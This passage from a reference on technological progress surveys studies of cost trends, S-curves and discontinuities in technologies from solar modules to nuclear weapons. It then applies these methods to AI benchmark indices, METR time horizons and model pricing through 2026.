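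The forecasts are useful but imprecise. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of five.

Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates's remark "Exponential improvement – that is rare", made in a comparison with computing. Their data suggest that computing has improved unusually fast, but that the shape of its curve is common. However, none of the six formulas was an S-curve, so Wright's and Moore's laws were compared only with each other and with closely related formulas.

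### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used mostly the same database, so their results are not independent of the earlier ones. Their model is different, though. Nagy and colleagues had treated each year's cost as a point scattered around a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond assumed a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

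where $y$ is the logarithm of cost, $\mu$ the average yearly change and $n_t$ a random shock. If a shock pushes the cost 10% below the line in the older model, the cost tends to return to the line. In a random walk it carries on from the new level at the usual rate. A discontinuity would simply be a very large shock.

The sample contains the 53 technologies, out of an initial 66, whose improvement was statistically significant. The table gives log rates of improvement for some of them. A log rate of $r$ means that cost falls by a fraction $1 - e^{-r}$ each year.

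| Technology | Years of data | Log rate of improvement | Yearly fall in cost | Typical size of a shock (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 39% | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | 0.45 | 36% | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.15 |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.02 |

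Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. On average, a technology that improved by 0.10 a year had shocks of about 0.10, so its yearly improvement commonly ranged from zero to twice its usual rate.

Farmer and Lafond then made every forecast that their data allowed, 8,212 in all. Each used only the five most recent yearly changes. If shocks have size $K$ and the forecast uses $m$ past changes, the expected squared error after $\tau$ years is

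$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from uncertainty about the average rate. With shocks of 0.10 and five past changes, the typical error after ten years is $0.10 \times \sqrt{30}$, or 0.55, a factor of about 1.7.

Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, but they grew with time as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that shocks are positively correlated, so that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. This correlation might reflect short bursts of progress, or it might come from the data, because yearly averages of a price that moves at random show some correlation of this kind.

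Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years. This is probably the best evidence in the paper against the idea that most industries go through fast S-curves. If rates of improvement often tripled and then fell back, using only recent data would work better than including figures from 15 years ago. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and their data include several clear examples, but the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

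They also looked for extreme shocks and found little sign of them. This test is weaker, because they divided each error by a volatility estimated from only five changes. Such estimates are often far too low by chance, so the model already predicts many extreme values, and a few real jumps could easily go unnoticed among them.

### Solar modules

Solar modules are the main worked example in Farmer and Lafond. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The price fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, which implies a fall of around 17% a year before 1980. The early rate was less than twice the later one, so at this coarse resolution the decline slowed gently and did not follow a fast S-curve.

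The price of solar modules rose well above its trend in the 2000s. Nagy and colleagues, whose data ended while the price was still above trend, attributed the rise partly to more expensive materials and reported that industry experts expected it to be short-lived. By 2013 the price was falling again. Farmer and Lafond forecast that it would keep falling by roughly 10% a year, with a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

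Other sources of energy have not improved in this way. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond also mention unpublished work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Steady improvement therefore seems more common if we don't count coal and minerals such as copper as technologies.

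### What these price series leave out

Of the 53 series, 39 have 20 or fewer years of data. The working test for a fast S-curve requires a slow period, a fast period and another slow period, all within about 20 years, so many of these series could contain only part of such a curve.

The price series tend to begin after a product goes on sale, because there is no market price to record before then. Nagy and colleagues also required production figures. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve considerably before production has built up. If the fastest progress comes early, the database will miss much of it. Aluminium seems to be an example. Its price fell by 23% a year between 1886 and 1900, but over the 40 years in Farmer and Lafond's data it fell by an average of 2% a year, so those years must come from the slower period afterwards.

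The database includes the burst of progress in DNA sequencing, but a single average rate obscures it. The cost fell by 57% a year on average, and by 95% in the steepest year. In the random-walk model, that year's decline is about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, which is rare but not implausible. However, the standard deviation is calculated from the same 12 changes, and it is so large partly because of that one year.

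Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies may also have removed some jumps. They kept a technology only if its average yearly improvement was significantly above zero. Suppose a price stays flat for 20 years except for one sudden fall of size $D$. The average yearly fall and its standard error are both $D/20$, so the test statistic is 1 for any $D$. The threshold is about 1.33, so they would have excluded this technology even if its price had dropped by 99%.

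This probably didn't happen often. Most of the 13 excluded series are fuels, foods, power plants and bulk chemicals, and nobody reports a sudden collapse in their cost. Some were excluded because they were too volatile. The price of American corn fell by about 2% a year, as fast as the price of milk, but its yearly shocks were more than eight times as large.

The sample is also narrow. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals. Many of those series come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so they end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of raw materials. Milk supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, because the number of possible forecasts grows with the square of a series' length. Giving each technology equal weight did not change Farmer and Lafond's results much.

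Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, which could mean that the curves were flattening. But all the forecasts of 15 years or more come from just 14 technologies, so a general slowdown is hard to distinguish from the particular histories of a few products.

### Do the curves look S-shaped?

The first commenter on Garfinkel's post thought many graphs like these were S-shaped, while the third saw exponential trends. A random walk could have produced either pattern. Its shocks accumulate, so a few good years in a row leave a steep section in the graph even if the underlying rate never changed.

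We can estimate how often this would produce an apparent fast S-curve. If a technology improves by 0.10 a year with shocks of 0.10, and we use the correlation between neighbouring years that best matched Farmer and Lafond's errors, its average rate over five years has a standard deviation of about 0.06. Five-year averages anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16 a year would therefore be common. If we divide 15 years into three five-year stretches, the middle one is at least three times as fast as both of the others about once in 40 tries. Someone who can choose where each stretch begins and ends will find more. So one or two apparent fast S-curves among 53 technologies would be unsurprising even if every technology's underlying rate of improvement were constant.

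The first commenter had said that somebody would need to run real regressions, and marketing researchers had already done something close to that. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported on 14 technologies whose performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose in irregular steps, rather than following single S-curves.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They tested it against the alternatives on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers, computer memory and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured in units such as light per watt or bytes per square inch.

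Sood and colleagues' model, Step And Wait, separately predicts the size of a technology's next improvement and the time until it arrives. Both predictions draw on the technology's own history, the histories of the other technologies and circumstances such as the number of competitors. The researchers held back the most recent five years of data and compared how well Step And Wait, an exponential curve, three kinds of S-curve and several other models predicted them. To make the comparison fair, they also built versions of the exponential and S-shaped models that could use the same extra information.

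Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional models, so neither a single S-curve nor a smooth exponential was the best description over five years. Sood and colleagues found that technologies with long waits between steps kept having large steps, which supports the first commenter's suspicion that the sizes of improvements vary greatly. When more technologies competed, steps were smaller and waits were longer, although one might have expected competition to speed up progress.

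Part of this result comes from how the data were constructed. A record of the best product on sale can only stay flat or rise, and it stays flat in any year when nobody launches a better one. Sood and colleagues also counted any improvement as a step, "however small". Such a series will look like a staircase even if engineers make steady progress between launches. Like M'Hamdi and Jeong's records of electronic components, it measures technical performance and not cost, which might have moved more smoothly.

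Progress that comes in steps can still have a steady average rate, as it did with the stack of S-curves. Step And Wait can therefore be the better model for the next five years even if Moore's law still describes the next 30 well.

### Trends chosen because they might jump

AI Impacts ran the largest search for discontinuities. Its researchers deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, asking for suggestions and offering a bounty for good ones. They investigated 38 trends from 21 areas. Of these trends, 20 had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to at least 100 years.

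Many of these steps came early in a poorly documented history, so the earlier trend was unclear. The researchers therefore also judged whether each step was robust, meaning a clear break from any plausible continuation of the past trend. Ten events produced a robust step of 100 years or more. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
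|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
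| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

None of these measures is a unit cost or output per worker. Several of the jumps also look much less impressive when judged by practical use. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire 75 miles, but it was too inaccurate to hit a target much smaller than a city, and its barrel wore out quickly. Its builders had given up accuracy and destructive power for range, and the altitude its shells reached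 was a by-product of that range.

Other jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. When the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, their plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in aircraft appeared in the transatlantic speed record all at once. Grace points out that someone watching both trends could have predicted a jump of this kind.

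### Nuclear weapons and syphilis

The most extreme case, nuclear weapons, combines several possible causes. Before 1945, explosives had improved over about a thousand years from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the earlier percentage rate of improvement, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years based on these round numbers, or about 7,000 by the investigation's calculation.

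Grace lists four features that may explain the jump. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, far denser than any chemical one. By the time physicists realised that such weapons were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale. The American government then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Finally, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so there was no small version to improve gradually.

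Even so, AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar from nuclear weapons, though the evidence is weak. A general who wanted to destroy a city with a single plane had gained thousands of years of progress, but he may have gained nothing if he only wanted the most explosive power for his budget.

Penicillin did not cause a sudden change in American deaths from syphilis, a measure further from the laboratory. These deaths had no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1916 and 2015. The number of cases fell steeply after 1941, also without a jump. AI Impacts looked only briefly at the effectiveness and full cost of treatment, and did not find a large discontinuity in either. Deaths depend on how many patients receive a drug and how long they have been ill, so a better treatment can't end them all in the year it appears.

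### Features jump more often than performance

AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they matched the purpose of the technology. A feature is a desirable trait that covers only a small part of that purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure comes close to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | With a step over 10 years | With a step of 100 years or more |
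|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

A feature can jump whenever somebody is willing to sacrifice everything else for it, as the builders of the Paris Gun did. Improving everything a buyer cares about at once is much harder, which probably explains the large difference between features and performance. This matters for the dispute about industries because unit cost and output per worker are closer to performance than to features.

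There are only six performance trends, though. If all the trends were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 11 out of 16 against none out of six less than 1% of the time. But they are not independent. For example, the same pyramid caused a jump in all three trends that concern the tallest structures.

AI Impacts looked at very few measures of cost, and none had a clear large discontinuity. The price of books fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, but the earlier trend is too uncertain to tell whether this was a substantial jump. The number of books produced per century did start growing faster, doubling every 43 years after the invention compared with every 104 years before it.

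Even in this sample, robust discontinuities of 100 years or more accounted for an average of only 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. Telecommunications had no discontinuity of more than ten years in its main measure between 1840 and 2015, although that period includes radio and optical fibre. Neither did particle accelerators or the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition. AI Impacts treats its counts as a loose upper bound on how often discontinuities occur in similar technologies. It adds that some trends covered only short periods and may have had more discontinuities than it found.

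### A list that nobody chose for jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged for himself that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

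Sempere assumed that about a third of the large discontinuities would survive an investigation like AI Impacts', because roughly a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had a robust jump equal to at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. That left four of 50 technologies, which he rounded to 10%. He also estimated that if a technology has such a jump at some point, the chance of it happening in any given year is around 1%.

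A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study objected that the two samples came from different stages of selection. AI Impacts had started with suspected jumps, done some quick research, and collected data only on the strongest candidates, so its figure of a third applied to those candidates. Sempere's judgements were more like the quick research. AI Impacts had also studied eight of his technologies and confirmed a jump in three, so a third might be slightly too low.

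The commenter also gave a reason to think Sempere's estimate was too high. Some entries on his list were very broad, such as robotics, and others were narrow, such as condoms. A jump in any technology within a broad field was enough to mark the whole field as discontinuous, so the rate for a single technology would be lower.

Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to correct his estimate, since three confirmed jumps were about the number expected if the true rate was a third. He then split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group. That is some evidence against the second objection, although the same person judged both the breadth of each field and the size of its jumps. Wikipedia's editors may also have introduced a bias, because technologies that changed the world suddenly are more likely to be included in a history of technology.

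Another commenter argued that with enough hindsight and archival work, anything can look continuous. Sempere answered that he had not judged the cases that way. Wartime radar, for example, went through several steadily improving versions, but so quickly that he counted it as a discontinuity. Under the working test for productivity curves, radar might count as a burst with no single large jump.

His notes do include one possible jump in unit cost. An automatic machine for blowing glass bottles, introduced in 1905, cut the cost of making 144 bottles from $1.80 by hand to 10 to 12 cents, a saving of about 94%. If costs had previously fallen by 3% a year, the machine was about 90 years ahead of trend, in the same range as the most cautious estimate for container cranes. As with containers, the comparison doesn't show how quickly the average bottle became cheaper.

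## AI's own capability and price curves

AI Impacts found no discontinuity in either of the two AI trends it studied, image recognition and chess. Both records end before the large language models now under debate, so they are mostly of historical interest, but each covers an event that many people remember as a breakthrough.

### AlexNet and Deep Blue

The first trend comes from ImageNet, a yearly competition in which programs labelled photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, AlexNet's result was three years ahead of trend if progress is measured by the raw error rate, four years by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. The last two measures are more sensible,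 because cutting errors from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting them from 50% to 49%, and the raw error rate counts both as the same improvement.

The trend is very weak because it rests on only two competitions, whose winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. If the 2011 winner had mislabelled one more image in every hundred, AlexNet would be almost 12 years ahead of the trend on the reciprocal measure, which would count as a discontinuity.

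The chess record is much better. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their ratings. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the top rating rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018. The one notable jump, in 2008, put the top rating four years ahead of trend. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, joined the list at the same time as faster computers, and the average program gained 120 points, so part of the jump came from the hardware.

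IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It was a special-purpose machine and never appeared on the Swedish rating list. Programs on ordinary computers passed the best humans in the following decade, also without a large jump, as their ratings rose steadily.

### One scale for many tests

Language models are harder to track, because most tests of them become useless within a few years. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and once the best models solve nearly all of them, it can't separate a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. They assumed that a model with capability $C$ gets the score

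$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha (C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* applies this method to regularly updated data. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the fit determines every other score. Because the scale has no meaningful zero, changes in the index should be read as differences in points, not percentages. These differences behave roughly like differences between logarithms. Ho and colleagues found that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of the length of task a model can complete. In their fit, each additional point corresponds to tasks about 17% longer. The working test for a fast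 S-curve compares percentage rates, so for this index we use points per year instead.

The table lists some of the models that set records. Scores up to GPT-5.5 Pro come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Astra's score comes from Epoch's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the last score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date | Model | Index | Points per year since the row above |
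|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 29 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 15 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 17 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 15 |
| By 11 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | over 30 |

Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the scale. An earlier edition had GPT-4 at 125.8.

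### The step of September 2024

The clearest step came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The record rose by 6.6 points in 84 days, or 0.23 years. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had risen by 3.0 points a year, so the step was

$$\frac{6.6}{3.0} - 0.23 \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

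ahead of trend. With GPT-4 at 125.8 instead, the answer is 1.8 years.

Both figures depend heavily on GPT-4's score, for which Epoch's 90% range is 121 to 130. If the true score was 130, there was no progress between the two models, and the step would be infinitely many years ahead of trend. A longer baseline is safer. Using data back to December 2021, Epoch AI put the rate before April 2024 at about 8 points a year, which makes o1-mini only 0.6 years ahead. The oldest scores are also very uncertain, but at that rate a ten-year discontinuity would have required a step of more than 80 points.

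GPT-4 may have been a bigger step in points. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113, which is 13 points lower than GPT-4. But there is no reliable trend from before GPT-4 to compare that step with.

In 2024, reasoning models brought a small jump in capability and, more importantly, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, which more than doubled. Epoch fits one line to the record-setting models that don't reason and another to those that do. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. On the day o1-mini came out, the second line was 4.7 points above the first, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

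Ho and colleagues let the data choose the date of the break. Their fit put it in April 2024, with capability growing by 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. A unit is about 24 index points, so these rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year. Reasoning could still be the cause, even though April is five months before the first reasoning model, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start bending early to pass through a later jump. Epoch's two lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, so a break in April is about what we should expect from a jump in September.

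The speed-up was 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues chose for detecting an acceleration. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. Their result alone therefore justifies only further investigation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked which best predicted the rest. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

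Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools. The three measures on which progress did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led a model to correct answers on practice problems, works best on such problems, and developers started using much more of it at about the time progress sped up. The index may therefore exaggerate how much faster AI has improved at work that is hard to check.

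### GPT-6 Astra and after

OpenAI's Astra, launched in September 2026, gained 5.3 points on the index over GPT-5.5 Pro, which had come out 133 days earlier. That is 15 points a year, almost exactly the usual rate for reasoning models, although Astra looked like a leap on several tests. Epoch's trend line, fitted to records up to June, predicted 165.3 for Astra's release date, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was about six weeks ahead of the line.

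Claude Fable 5.2 is further from the trend line. Bogaart and colleagues say that its result of 174 is above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. The line gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was therefore at least five months ahead, and close to the top of the range or above it. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #195* that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matches Fable 5.2.

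The rise from Astra to Fable 5.2 is slightly larger in points than the step to o1-mini, but the trend has become steeper, so a rise of the same size now represents less time. At 14 points a year, 7 points take only half a year, so Fable 5.2 was about four to six months ahead of a trend starting from Astra. It is too early to say whether these models mark another change of slope, especially as the newest scores are the least certain. The 90% range for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, is more than six points wide.

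On the working test, the index so far shows a change of slope. The rate rose by a factor of 2.3 between Epoch's two lines, below the test's threshold of three, and it hasn't fallen back. If it falls back within the next decade or so, the result will depend on the baseline, because the current rate is more than three times the 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A new test with a ceiling

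Astra's gain looked most sudden on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the test's maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

The test didn't exist before March, so there is no earlier trend for converting the rise into years of progress. The scores are also percentages, and the formula above turns a steady rise in capability into a sudden rise in score. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 166 on the Epoch scale and a slope of 0.5 per point.

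| Capability | Score |
|---|---|
| 155 | 0.4% |
| 160 | 5% |
| 165 | 38% |
| 170 | 88% |
| 175 | 99% |

Each row represents about four months of progress at the current rate. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that AI made no progress for a long time, suddenly learned to solve the puzzles, and then stopped improving. All three impressions would come from the test. Real benchmarks don't follow the formula exactly, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores resemble what it produces when capability grows steadily.

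The score also depends on the harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize measured 62.7% with its standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. That 37-percentage-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Astra. OpenAI cites the higher figure and says Astra saturates the test. It also reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so neither test leaves much room for a better model to score higher.

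### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure without a fixed upper limit. It records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ the model's horizon, METR fits

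$$\text{chance of success} = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big).$$

The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Days per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 174 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 188 |
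| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 62 |

The first four horizons are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth, so the shorter intervals are rough.

METR's own fitted trends are steadier than the growth rates between these pairs of models. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, from Anthropic among others, are closer to four months. As with the Epoch index, the slope changed without a large jump. Even if we take 196 days as the normal doubling time and ignore every model between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the last step in the table was less than half a year ahead of trend.

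AI could change enormously in a single release without meeting AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, because the time horizon grows so fast. At a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies the horizon by about 145,000. To reach the threshold, a model would have to go overnight from tasks that take a person one minute to tasks that take 2,400 hours, which is more than a working year.

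METR's May 2026 update estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so estimating it requires enough tasks that the model fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

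Cyber security gives a partly independent check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how well they do hacking tasks without human help. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the newest models did better than the institute's earlier trend predicted. It also estimates that METR's 80% horizon, a stricter version that requires success four times out of five, doubles every 4.2 months. Hacking is another field where a computer can easily check success, so these results don't show whether the speed-up extends to other kinds of work.

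### An S-curve through the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 9 February 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. It uses METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

Ge and colleagues first fit a single logistic curve to the horizon. Its steepest point falls on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they wrote. The curve fits the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself. On their measure, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts as 16 minutes, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds hardly counts. The last few models therefore determine most of the fit.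 Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

Later models exceeded the ceiling that this single S-curve implies. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's steepest point with a horizon of 214 minutes on METR's newer scale, so the ceiling should be no more than about twice that, or seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released four days before the date on the paper, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview followed with at least 16.

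Their second model is more interesting. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\big).$$

Here $b$ and $r$ are logistic curves in the release date $t$, and $r$ applies only to reasoning models. The fitted base curve is steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. On this account, gains from base models were starting to slow when reasoning arrived and kept the total growing, which makes this a stack of two S-curves. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several logistic curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component passes its steepest point, and levels off after the last one does unless someone adds a new component.

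This model is much harder to test, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then the best models were already beyond the range that METR can measure well. We therefore have to rely on other measures, which show no plateau so far. The Epoch index rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, faster than before. If the old relation between the index and METR's horizon still held, that rise would mean a horizon about six times as long. This is only a rough guide, because Ho and colleagues fitted the relation to much weaker models, but a plateau in the horizon would be hard to reconcile with such a rise in the index.

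The claim about base models could be tested more directly using their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and doesn't depend on reasoning. According to Zvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has shared how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and suggested it as a measure of progress.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a firm forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. They are right about the fragility, because we can't use fifteen models to distinguish an exponential from the early part of an S-curve, for the same reason that we couldn't use the first decade of the logistic example at the start of this reference. But any ceiling estimated from those models has the same weakness, and the first estimate was too low by a factor of at least two.

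### What a fixed capability costs to train

None of these curves shows a unit cost. The closest equivalent for AI is the price of a fixed level of capability. There are two such prices, one for training a model and one for using it.

Ho and colleagues estimate how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given capability. They looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. Within each family the training method was the same and only the amount of computation differed. Capability rose by about 0.168 units each time the computation grew by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). Across the best models from all developers, capability at a fixed amount of computation rose by about 0.297 units a year. Better methods therefore saved a factor of

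$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year, a fall of 83%. Cheaper AI chips come on top of that. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and the three families give anything from no saving at all to a factor of 50.

The same numbers suggest that if developers stopped increasing the computation they use, progress would slow to a little over half its usual rate, or to between a fifth and nine-tenths of it if we use the full range. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods account for about 0.3. As with transistors, the steady trend depends on inputs that have been growing very fast.

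### What it costs to use

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. In July 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a much smaller model with about the same score on the Epoch index (126.9 against 126.2), for $0.15 and $0.60. The price of this level of capability had fallen by a factor of 100 to 200 in 16 months, or about 97% a year, which matches the steepest one-year fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. Hardware was getting about 30% cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of only 1.6 over the same period. The rest must have come from smaller models, better training, more efficient software and thinner margins.

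Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch report that goes further, finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This is plausible for models like these two, which both answer directly and so use similar numbers of tokens. For reasoning models, the price per token can be misleading. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens for a task, while a new one costs $1 per million and needs 20,000. Tokens are 90% cheaper, but the task now costs two cents instead of one.

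Astra illustrates the opposite case. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, finds that a task costs only about 60% more when both models run at their highest settings, which implies that Astra needs roughly a third fewer tokens. Astra is also the better model, scoring 53 on the company's index compared with 47 for Sol.

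Whether capability became cheaper then depends on which level of performance we hold fixed. Before Astra, a buyer who wanted a score of 53 had to use Claude Fable 5.1, at $7.63 a task. Astra cost $3.26, 57% less. But OODA Loop reports that a buyer satisfied with Sol's performance would have paid more for Astra, because its higher prices outweighed the savings from using fewer tokens.

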